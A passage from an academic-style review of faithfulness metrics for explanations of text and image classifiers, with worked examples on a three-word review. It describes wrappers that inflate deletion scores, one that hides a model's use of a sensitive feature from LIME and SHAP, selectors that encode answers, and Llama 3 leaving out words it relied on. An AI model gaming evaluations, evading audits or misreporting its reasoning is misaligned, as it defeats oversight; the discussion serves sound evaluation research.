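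A metric that uses only rankings cannot show how much each word matters. Zhou and Shah's software outputs scores that are easy to mistake for such measurements. For the sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", it gives "beautiful" 9.5, "triumph" 8.5 and "its" 7.5. These scores are evenly spaced ranks, all shifted by the same amount so that as many words as possible have the right sign, positive for words that support the prediction and negative for words that oppose it. They don't show whether "beautiful" matters slightly more than "triumph" or far more.

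Zhou and Shah acknowledge the limitation but reply that nobody has properly studied whether the exact values are useful, that many software packages show only the top few features anyway, and that popular metrics rarely consider values. The last point mostly describes the problem. Edin and colleagues use a linear model whose four features contribute exactly 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to an output of 1. On their version of comprehensiveness, this correct attribution scores 0.75, the best possible. An attribution of 0.01, 0.02, 0 and 0.97 gets the same score, even though it credits almost the whole output to the last feature.

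## Deletion tests: how they can be inflated and how they have been repaired

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on both the model and the explanation, so changing either one can improve a score. Zhou and Shah searched for a higher-scoring explanation of a fixed model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, instead changed the model and kept the explanations the same. On one set of film reviews, they raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions on complete reviews. They did this by exploiting the fact that all deletion tests run the model on texts with missing words.

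### What models do when words are missing

A text with half its words deleted is usually an out-of-distribution input, and ordinary training does little to make a model handle it sensibly. In an example from *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023), a classifier labels "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with 99.1 percent confidence. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers its confidence to 71.7 percent. Masking "The" and "and" as well, which leaves only "words", raises it to 94.8 percent.

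Two models can also respond very differently to deletion. Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models, on detecting toxic Wikipedia comments. The models were about equally accurate, but BERT scored 30.4 on a deletion metric and RoBERTa scored 11.8. RoBERTa kept its original answer on 86 percent of the comments however many words were masked, compared with 9 percent for BERT. Keeping the same answer may even be desirable here, because about 91 percent of the comments were harmless and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that deletion metrics can be used to compare explanations of one model but shouldn't be used to compare different models.

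Strange inputs are a problem only for some purposes. Hase and colleagues point out that if a trained model's score drops when a word is removed, the removal clearly caused the drop. They object to strange inputs because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words, and an explainer replaces the word with a mask symbol to see how much it mattered. The model never saw that symbol while learning the task, so its response depends largely on its design and its random starting values, and an explanation based on that response partly reflects them too.

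How words are removed also affects the result. Zhou and Shah deleted them outright and left the out-of-distribution problem to others. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. For RoBERTa on movie-review sentences, the same combination of model and data that Zhou and Shah used, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than leaving the words in place and blocking the model's attention to them.

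### A wrapper that raises the score

Hsia and colleagues use these odd inputs deliberately. They put a wrapper around an existing model, built and used as follows:

1. For every training text, they make two partial versions. One has only the words that the explainer ranks in the top 10 percent, and the other has all the remaining words.
2. They train a second network, the case detector, to recognize whether a text is complete, has only the important words, or lacks them. For partial texts, it also learns which label the explanation was for.
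3. If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original model and returns that model's answer.
4. If the text has only the important words, the wrapper reports 100 percent confidence in the label.
5. If the important words are missing, the wrapper reports zero confidence in the label and 100 percent in some other label.

In their example, a model assigns a probability of 70 percent to a review being positive and 40 percent once the important words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 40 percent with zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7.

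Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both metrics and they can add the two. These are their results on film reviews:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sum with sufficiency | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
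| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Attention means the weights that the model assigns to words. The random explainer highlights words without using the model, yet with the wrapper it easily beats LIME without the wrapper. The sum cannot exceed 1, and LIME with the wrapper reached that limit on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. With the wrapper, the sum falls short of 1 on the film reviews because the case detector, which was between 85 and 94 percent accurate there, makes mistakes.

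A little algebra shows why the sum is so easy to manipulate. For a rationale r, it is

[f(x) − f(x without r)] + [f(r) − f(x)] = f(r) − f(x without r)

The score for the complete text, f(x), cancels out, as it does in Zhou and Shah's Δ, which averages this difference over every possible cut. The model gives the complete three-word review a score of 0.95. Changing that score to 0.55 would leave every Δ unchanged, because Δ depends only on the scores for the texts with one or two words.

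### Changing the model and changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues conclude that Goodhart's law has invalidated these metrics. Zhou and Shah considered the same law and decided that it largely did not affect their search. The findings are compatible because the two papers optimized different things.

The wrapper shows that deletion scores are unsuitable for ranking models, or systems that combine a model with an explainer. Hsia and colleagues reject the objection that they were just gaming the metric. They argue that people are supposed to optimize a benchmark, and that a good one, such as the error rate in image recognition, rewards only real improvements. Their argument seems right for a public leaderboard where entrants bring their own models.

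Someone who has to explain one particular model is in a different position. The wrapped model's high score is accurate in a sense, since removing the highlighted words sharply lowers its confidence. But the score describes how the model treats texts that occur only in a test.

The metric can still mislead when the model is held fixed. The wrapped and unwrapped models agree on complete reviews, but one scores 0.18 and the other 0.89, so the score cannot depend only on how a model treats real text. Ordinary models also react to missing words in accidental ways, and a search over explanations may exploit those reactions. An outside auditor also has to consider that the model's owner might have added a wrapper. Slack and others, cited by Hsia and colleagues, built one that hides a model's use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

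### EVAL-X and encoded answers

A related problem affects systems in which one network, the selector, picks out a few features and a second network, the predictor, receives only those. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe a selector that chose a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still named the digit correctly 96 percent of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about the digit, but the selector had identified the digit from the whole image and used the pixel's position to pass the answer to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding.

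Their remedy, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator to judge the selected features. The evaluator learns to predict labels from inputs in which each feature has a 50 percent chance of being removed. It never trains with the selector, so it cannot learn the code, and its accuracy should drop sharply if the selector relies on one.

Hsia and colleagues passed the EVAL-X test with highlights chosen by word counts. They take the model's prediction, say "positive", and highlight the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews in the training data. These highlights depend on the model only through its final answer, so they reveal nothing about how it reached that answer. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7 percent, against 92.5 percent for the model itself, which is within the 10 percent drop that Hsia and colleagues allow before they consider an explainer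 caught. With 100 words the two accuracies were almost equal. With five words the evaluator's accuracy was only 77.6 percent, so EVAL-X does catch the shortest versions of this method. But anyone with access to the evaluator can pass with a single highlighted word, by trying words until one produces the desired label.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition. An explanation encodes if the fact that the explainer chose certain features says more about the label than the features themselves do. In symbols, the label y and the choice E are dependent even when the values of the chosen features are known:

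y ⊥̸ E | x_v = a

Here v is the set of chosen features, a is their values, and E records whether the explainer chose exactly that set. The dependence must occur with nonzero probability.

One of their examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c. The label has a 90 percent chance of matching a if c lands heads, and a 90 percent chance of matching b if c lands tails. Suppose an explainer shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never shows c. A reader who knows only that a is heads should give the label a 70 percent chance of being heads, because half the time the label depends on b instead. A reader who also knows the explainer's rule can infer that c was heads and raise the estimate to 90 percent, so the extra 20 points come from the explainer's choice of coin, not from the value of a.

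The probabilities in this example fix how each explanation would score with a perfect evaluator:

| Explanation shows | Average log probability (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 | 90% |
| only whichever of a and b matters (encoding) | −0.44 | 90% |
| always c | −0.69 | 50% |

Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Their proof uses log probabilities, while Hsia and colleagues tested the trick on accuracy and a related measure, so both results can hold. Accuracy checks only whether the evaluator's best guess is right, so it cannot distinguish the first two explanations in the table.

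Even with log probabilities, the encoding explanation scores higher than the one that always shows c, whose selection doesn't depend on any hidden feature. This matters when an explainer may show only one feature, because the best explanation in the table needs two. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the amount of encoding. They prove that a large enough penalty ranks any non-encoding explanation above any encoding one. But the necessary size can depend on which two explanations are compared, so with a fixed penalty, an explanation that encodes only slightly could still score higher than a non-encoding one.

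They applied the penalized score to explanations from Llama 3, a large language model. Each film review contained one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model to judge the film and select every word it had relied on. In more than 70 percent of cases, it selected the right adjective but left out the ending, which it must have used to find that adjective.

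### Retraining after removal

If the problem is that models have never seen incomplete inputs, one solution is to train them on such inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR blanks out the pixels that an explainer ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on incomplete images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information.

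But the new network is not the one the explanation was meant to explain. In the three-word review, a model might rely on "great" and ignore "superb". With "great" removed, a newly trained model can learn to use "superb" instead, so accuracy barely falls even though the explanation was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for simple models that ignore redundant features, and suggest recomputing the importance scores after each round of retraining. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, and it scores a whole dataset of explanations at once, so it doesn't show whether a particular explanation is good.

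Retraining can also reintroduce encoding. If the explainer's choices depend on the label, the new network can learn to predict the label from the positions of the gaps. In the coin example, Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives its best possible score to the explainer that hides c. Once the coin that matters is removed, the other two carry no information about the label, so ROAR cannot penalize the explainer for omitting c.

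*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that an attribution with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score, and finds that blurring a heat map often improves its score. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) proposes a partial fix, which compares how well new networks predict from the highest-ranked features and from the lowest-ranked ones. A random ranking then scores zero on average, which gives ROAR a sensible baseline, but the test still measures new networks rather than the original model.

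### Training the model on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues train the model to handle incomplete texts before explaining its predictions. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with 50 to 95 percent of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. They then use the same model for both the predictions and the deletion test. Its accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average on complete texts across six datasets, and rose by as much as 22.9 points on incomplete texts.

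This training also gives some evidence about whether a search over explanations exploits odd behaviour in a model that nobody has tampered with. The next table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for ordinary models and models trained on incomplete texts. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Local search is Hase and colleagues' best method.

| Method | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, incomplete texts | BoolQ, ordinary | BoolQ, incomplete texts |
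|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search | 88.0 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

On BoolQ, local search loses 25 points and its lead over LIME shrinks from about 21 points to 12. Random search falls from slightly ahead of LIME to slightly behind it. Hase and colleagues explain that words whose removal sends a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the model has never learned to handle missing words. But on SNLI, local search loses little and its lead over LIME grows. So some of what a search finds in an ordinary model is probably accidental, but the amount varies greatly by task.

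Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to any number of missing words. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch complete and removes a random share of the words, from none to all, from each text in the other half. They then compare the model's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on masked validation texts to check whether the test texts are still out-of-distribution. The check often found out-of-distribution inputs for ordinary models but almost never for models trained with masked fine-tuning, although it can't prove that there are none. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on complete texts on any of 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as long.

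To score an explainer, they mask the top tenth of the words, recompute the importance of the rest, mask another tenth, and continue until nothing is left. The score is how much further accuracy falls than it does under random masking. These are the results on SST:

| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 16.6 |
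| Gradient | 12.2 |

A signed explainer separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, whereas an absolute one reports only how much each word matters. Switching from absolute to signed scores alone raises occlusion's result from 16.6 to 51.6. With signed scores, the test can remove the supporting words first and push the model into the opposite answer, which lowers accuracy further than masking the whole text would. The gap between beam search and the gradient, which is unsigned here, is therefore weaker evidence of the search's quality than it seems. Signed occlusion is the fairer comparison, and beam search leads it by less than five points.

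*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls these faithfulness-measurable models and proposes building models this way as a general approach. The model only has to make the test meaningful and quick to compute. A search can then find the explanation, so the model needn't be simple enough to serve as its own explanation. This fills the main technical gap in Zhou and Shah's proposal. It doesn't protect against a deliberate wrapper, which someone could add after training, so the person running the test has to control the model or at least trust whoever does.

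### One explanation for ten metrics

The theorem behind Guo and colleagues' DeepFaith method covers ten faithfulness metrics. Four check whether the summed attributions of a set of features track the effect of removing that set. The other six remove or insert features in ranked order. Guo and colleagues say they establish that an explanation optimal on all ten metrics exists, but their proposition assumes that it does.

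The proof relies on a strong assumption, that the ideal explanation has the best possible correlation between sums and effects for every collection of sets, including collections of just two. With two sets, the correlation is 1 if the explanation orders them correctly and −1 if it doesn't, so the explanation has to order every pair of sets correctly. The top three features have a larger sum than any other three, so removing them must do at least as much damage as removing any other three. The same holds for every other number of features, so no other ranking can do more damage at any step of a deletion test. Redundant words can make such a ranking impossible, as they do in the three-word review.

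The assumption has another awkward consequence. If the ideal explanation orders every pair of sets correctly, it also orders every pair of single features correctly, and that order is the occlusion order (unless some features tie). Wherever the theorem applies, then, plain occlusion already gives the best ranking on all six ranked metrics, and nobody needs to train a network to find it. The published results suggest that this is not the usual situation. For one model of film reviews, occlusion had an average rank of 4.6 among nine methods. If it had come first on six metrics and last on the other four, its average would have been 4.2. (The software may remove words differently for occlusion than for the metrics, which could account for some of this.)

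In practice, DeepFaith is a network that learns to imitate other explainers. Guo and colleagues run up to 14 existing methods on each input, discard near-duplicates and any explanation that does poorly on one of the ten metrics, and train the network on the rest. Later in training, they also reward it for matching sums to effects. DeepFaith had the best average rank, or tied for it, on all 12 tasks, but Guo and colleagues had used the same ten metrics to select its training examples, so it was likely to do well on them. It also remains far from the ideal in the theorem. The correlation between sums and effects, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.79 for a small model that predicts age group from health data and 0.03 for a large image classifier.

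## Attribution scores as local approximations of the model

In 2018, Ancona and others introduced a test that measures the correlation between summed attributions and the effects of removing features. The sum of the attributions for a set of features serves as a prediction of how much the model's score will drop when those features are removed. In the three-word review, "great" gets 0.175 and "superb" gets 0.170, so deleting both words should lower the score by 0.345. This is close to the real drop of 0.35. But deleting only "great" should lower the score by 0.175, and the real drop is 0.02.

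*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) built on that measure and turned such errors into a metric. Unlike comprehensiveness, the metric uses the sizes of the attributions and not just their order. The explanation that scores best on it can be computed directly from a formula, and several well-known explainers are special cases of that formula.

### Infidelity and the explanation that minimizes it

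Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the change that an attribution predicts and the change that actually occurs:

INFD(Φ) = E[(I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

Φ is the attribution, and I is a random change to the input, called a perturbation. The product I·Φ multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results. When the perturbation deletes words, I has a 1 for each deleted word and a 0 for each remaining word, so I·Φ is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. Lower infidelity is better. The definition doesn't specify the perturbations, so whoever runs the test chooses them, and might delete words, change pixels slightly or replace the whole input with a noisy baseline.

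After that choice, finding the best explanation is ordinary linear regression, with the perturbations as inputs and the changes in score as outputs:

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

(Yeh and colleagues write the last factor with integrated gradients, which is equivalent because integrated gradients account for the full change in score.) The matrix E[I Iᵀ] must have an inverse, so the perturbations must vary enough to distinguish the features. A test that always deletes all three words of the review doesn't meet this condition. Every list of scores that adds up to 0.45 then has zero infidelity, even one that gives 0.45 to "watchable" and nothing to the other two words.

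Yeh and colleagues prove that three familiar explainers minimize infidelity, each for its own perturbations:

- If each perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best attribution is the change in score divided by the change in the feature. As the amount shrinks, this becomes the gradient.
- If each perturbation deletes one feature, the best attribution is the resulting drop in score, which is occlusion.
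- If the perturbations delete sets of features of every size, with suitable weights, the best attribution is the Shapley value.

The result for the Shapley value has a catch. The weight for deleting k of d features is proportional to

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. If k equals d, the formula divides by zero, and an infinite weight cannot be a probability. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, treat the infinite weights as a constraint: the fit must be exact for the empty input and the complete one, so the attributions must add up to the whole difference between those two scores. The constraint matters. If a tester simply leaves out the infinite weights, the best list for the three-word review is 0.119 for "great", 0.114 for "superb" and 0.049 for "watchable", which adds up to 0.282 instead of 0.45.

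### The Shapley value as a regression

According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), Charnes and others proved in 1988 that the constrained regression returns the Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP, the standard way to estimate Shapley values, runs the regression on a sample of the possible deletions, because the number of deletions doubles with each added feature.

Three words need no sampling. In the form that *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) gives, the weight for a text with t of its n words is 1/C(n − 2, t − 1). For n = 3 that is 1 for the one-word texts and 1 for the two-word texts, so all six partial reviews count equally. (With four words, the two-word texts would count half as much as the others.)

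The fitted model predicts 0.50 for the empty review and adds a fixed number for each word present. The three numbers must total 0.45 so that the prediction for the complete review is 0.95. Errors can therefore occur only on the six partial reviews. Each word's number determines the predictions for two of these, the review with only that word and the review missing only that word. "Great" alone scores 0.82, which the fitted model matches if the number for "great" is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The review without "great" scores 0.93, which the fitted model matches if the number is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. The midpoint, 0.17, gives the smallest total squared error.

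| Word | Value that fits the word alone | Value that fits the review without it | Midpoint | Midpoint + 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.170 | **0.175** |
| superb | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.165 | **0.170** |
| watchable | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | **0.105** |

The midpoints total 0.435, which is 0.015 short. Spreading the shortfall evenly adds the least error and gives the same Shapley values as the six orders of arrival. The third column shows occlusion. With three words, the Shapley value is therefore the midpoint between what a word adds to an empty review and what its removal subtracts from a full one, plus an equal share of the remainder.

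The compromise fits some texts badly. It predicts 0.675 for "great" alone, where the real score is 0.82, and 0.775 for "superb, watchable", where the real score is 0.93. For "watchable" alone and for "great, superb" it is off by only 0.005.

Infidelity can now compare the two explainers, and the winner depends on the deletions:

| Deletions in the test | Occlusion | Shapley value | Best possible |
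|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0.0146 | 0 |
| One or two words, each set equally likely | 0.0152 | 0.0136 | 0.0058 |
| All three words | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 |

Neither explainer is best in the middle row, where the winner is the unconstrained list that starts with 0.119.

Yeh and colleagues found the same dependence in experiments on images. They argued that deleting scattered pixels removes little information because the neighbouring pixels remain, so they deleted square patches instead and computed the optimal explanation for those deletions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this explanation had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for the gradient and integrated gradients. They say this is expected, because their explanation minimizes infidelity. When they switched to the perturbations that define the Shapley value, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

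They also tested the metric on people. They trained one model to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to work out from explanations which half of the image a model used. People were right 88 percent of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity, and between 47 and 53 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, with three gradient-based methods. But the perturbations were the two halves of the image, so the explanation that minimized infidelity matched the participants' task, while the others had to divide their scores among thousands of pixels. The result supports choosing perturbations to suit the question more strongly than it supports infidelity in general.

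### Eight explainers in one framework

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea to eight explainers. All of them, they argue, replace the complicated model f with a simple model g that behaves similarly near the input, and report the weights of g. In symbols, the explanation is

g* = the g in G that minimizes E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

G is the set of allowed simple models, here linear models. The random variable ξ produces altered versions of the input x, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how much the model f and the simple model g differ on an altered input. g has to match the model's scores if ℓ is squared error, or the gradients of those scores if ℓ is a gradient-matching loss.

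| Explainer | How it alters the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Adds random noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | Gradient matching |
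| LIME | Deletes random features, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Deletes random features, with the Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Deletes one feature at a time | Squared error |

Gradient matching leads to SmoothGrad because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, and the slope with the smallest average squared distance from a set of gradients is their average. C-LIME compares scores instead of slopes, but with enough samples it converges to the same explanation.

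Occlusion fits the framework less well than it appears to in the table. In Han and colleagues' proof, its simple model predicts the drop in the score rather than the score itself. But their definition allows a loss of zero only if f and g agree on the altered inputs, and occlusion's loss is zero even though 0.02 is far from the model's score for any version of the review. Infidelity describes occlusion better because it is defined in terms of changes in the score. Han and colleagues leave out Grad-CAM and several other popular heat-map methods, in some cases because the maps can be independent of the model they are supposed to explain.

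### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove that no explanation fits everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve:

d(f, G) = min over g of the largest ℓ(f, g) over all inputs

By the theorem, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. The proof uses the input on which the explanation does worst. The error there is at least d, because d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve. The second neighbourhood is then one that stretches from the original input to that one.

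The three-word review shows where d comes from. If every word adds a fixed amount, the predictions for the empty review and the full review must have the same total as the predictions for "great" and "superb, watchable", because each pair contains every word once. The model's actual outputs total 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45 for the first pair and 0.82 + 0.93 = 1.75 for the second. These totals differ by 0.30, so at least one of the four predictions must be wrong by 0.075 or more, whatever the weights.

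The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that every explanation fails in some neighbourhood, but not that a rival would do better there, and the neighbourhood where it fails may include inputs that nobody cares about. The definition of g* gives a more useful conclusion. Each explainer minimizes its own loss in its own neighbourhood, so no other list of weights can achieve a lower loss there. Han and colleagues say that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, and that specifying both a neighbourhood and a loss determines the best explanation.

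### Recovering a model that is already simple

If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem is uninformative. Han and colleagues use this case to check explainers. When f belongs to the class of simple models, the explanation should be f itself for some neighbourhood of the explainer's type. They call this condition model recovery.

For f = 2a + 3b at a = 5 and b = 0, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, 2 and 3. The other five methods return the weights multiplied by the inputs, 10 and 0, and so fail the check. Failing them seems a little severe, since 10 and 0 is a good answer to where the output of 10 came from. Yeh and colleagues treat the two kinds of answer as different and compare explanations only within each kind. Han and colleagues themselves note that a small change to the loss would make the five methods return 2 and 3.

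Even with the change, deletion can miss a feature that matters. If f = sin(wa) and a = π, f is zero for every whole number w, and it is still zero when a is replaced by 0. An explainer that only deletes features therefore cannot distinguish w = 1 from w = 2, or detect that f depends on a.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend noise for continuous features and deletion for features that are either present or absent. They find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete features with more than two values. This advice rules out some bad matches between method and data. But it could not have settled the dispute between the Shapley order and the occlusion order, because LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all pass the check for deleted words.

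### Contests that the neighbourhood decides

In one experiment, Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with less change being better. They tested the same explanations with two kinds of perturbation. The five methods that delete features or scale the input did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added.

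The choice of neighbourhood therefore determines both the explanation and which explainer is likely to score best, much as the method of removing words did in Ju and colleagues' experiment. Such comparisons are still somewhat informative, because explainers work from samples and some estimate their own optimum badly. A test may also use a neighbourhood that none of the explainers was built for, as in the middle row of the infidelity table.

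Even two deletion-based explainers can disagree if they delete differently. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the patches they removed, as well as the replacements, such as the lowest value in the image, a patch from elsewhere or the same pixels in shuffled order. The resulting heat maps sometimes contradicted each other for the same network. Schlegel and Hänsch add that a replacement value in a radar image can have a physical meaning, so the usual grey square is not necessarily neutral.

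The measured fit also depends on the region tested. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) fitted simple models around 50 inputs near the decision boundary of a small network. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the input being explained. Only 4.3 percent of the test points were that close, so they barely affected the average. The error close to the input is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model does with cases very like their own.

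A neighbourhood can also consist largely of impossible inputs. Burger added random noise to five features of census records, and about 73 percent of the altered records contained something impossible, usually a negative capital gain or loss. Keeping the correlations between the features didn't help. Most people have zero capital gains and zero capital losses, and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so about three quarters of such records end up with at least one negative value.

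Even a fixed test may not single out one explanation in practice. In another experiment on census records, Burger shuffled the values of each feature among the sampled records before fitting LIME's linear model. This changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a fresh sample without shuffling. The linear model's error on real records rose only slightly, from 0.00642 to 0.00656. The test has a best explanation, but others with a different top feature score almost as well.

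### What a user can infer from the scores

People usually want to predict from an explanation what the model would do in another case. An applicant who sees that income counted for 0.4 in a credit score may conclude that a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large group of explainers this inference can be no better than random guessing.

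The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline score. It is linear if, roughly, the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. The theorems also require the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

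A model with one feature can show the problem. Suppose the model's score is 0.5 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 0.9 at the input, where the feature is 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.4. One model's score might rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 and keep rising past the input. Another's might peak at 1.0 when the feature is 0.8, then fall through 0.9 when the feature is 1. Both models have the same attribution, but a small increase in the feature from its input value raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this argument to single features of larger models.

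This is compatible with Han and colleagues' framework. Integrated gradients are the best fit along the whole path from the baseline to the input, but the applicant is asking about a short step from the input. The plain gradient isn't complete, but it answers that question if the step is small enough. The theorems describe what can happen rather than how every trained network behaves, but in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments complete and linear methods often came close to random guessing. They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, for example by raising the income and looking at the new score. Zhou and Shah give much the same advice about metrics.

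Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask for less. They don't require an explanation to answer any particular question, only to tell the user something that the prediction didn't. Their definition has three steps:

1. The user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as decision trees.
2. The prediction f(x) rules out every function in the class that gives x a different score. The explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation.
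3. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it excludes a combination of predictions that was still possible before.

This requirement is weak, since any restriction on the model's behavior in a small region around x satisfies it, but common explainers still fail to meet it when the function class is rich. The gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because a function can stay extremely close to a straight line and still have a tiny wiggle at x that gives it almost any slope there. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, but limiting how fast its slope can change does, because the slope at x then gives information about nearby points.

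SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the user knows a maximum depth. The version that Günther and colleagues study replaces missing features with values from other data, so its explanation of an input x depends only on the model's average score and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. A random sample of continuous data almost never includes such inputs, and a deep enough tree can treat them separately from all other inputs. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

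These results apply to tabular data and concern what a user can rule out with certainty, which is a demanding standard. Even a million predictions from a model known only to be differentiable don't restrict what it does on the next input, yet people reasonably rely on test results because they expect trained models to be fairly regular. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future work, and they say that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data. For high-stakes uses, they recommend giving the user extra information with the explanation, such as a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

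The negative results don't apply to the three-word review because it has only eight possible inputs. A reader who knows the complete review's score and its three Shapley values has three equations for the other seven scores. These equations rule out many models, but infinitely many still fit.

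## Stability and simplicity, which a useless explanation can satisfy

Subhash and colleagues point out that people who see an explanation for one input often assume it also holds for similar inputs. If a one-dollar rise in income would completely change a loan applicant's explanation, relying on it for next year's application could be a mistake. People also have limited time and attention, so they tend to prefer short explanations. Researchers have metrics for both stability and simplicity, but an explanation can get the best score on either one while containing no information about the model.

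### Metrics with an empty optimum

Yeh and colleagues measure stability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a distance r:

SENS(Φ, x, r) = max ||Φ(y) − Φ(x)||, over all y with ||y − x|| ≤ r

Φ(x) is the list of attributions that the explainer returns for x. The usual metric for simplicity is complexity, the sum of the absolute values of these attributions, and lower values are better. Some researchers count the non-zero attributions instead.

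An explainer that returns the same list for every input, such as the same number for every pixel, has a max-sensitivity of zero and doesn't need to run the model. If the list is all zeros, its complexity is zero too. The definition-evaluation duality still holds formally, since each metric has an optimum, but nobody would accept these optima as explanations. The formulas for comprehensiveness and infidelity (the error in predicting how the score changes) contain the model score, so their optima depend on the model, whereas the formulas for stability and complexity contain only explanations.

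Complexity can also mislead when we use it to compare reasonable explanations. In the three-word review, the Shapley values have a complexity of 0.45 and the occlusion values 0.15. Occlusion looks three times simpler only because it leaves most of the score unattributed.

A third kind of metric measures how evenly the total attribution is spread over the features. It rules out the all-zero list, which has no total to spread, but gives a perfect score to any list that credits a single word, even an irrelevant one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by known amounts and tested whether six metrics detected the damage. Complexity and sparseness, which rewards concentrated attributions, gave better scores to the damaged explanations than to the intact ones.

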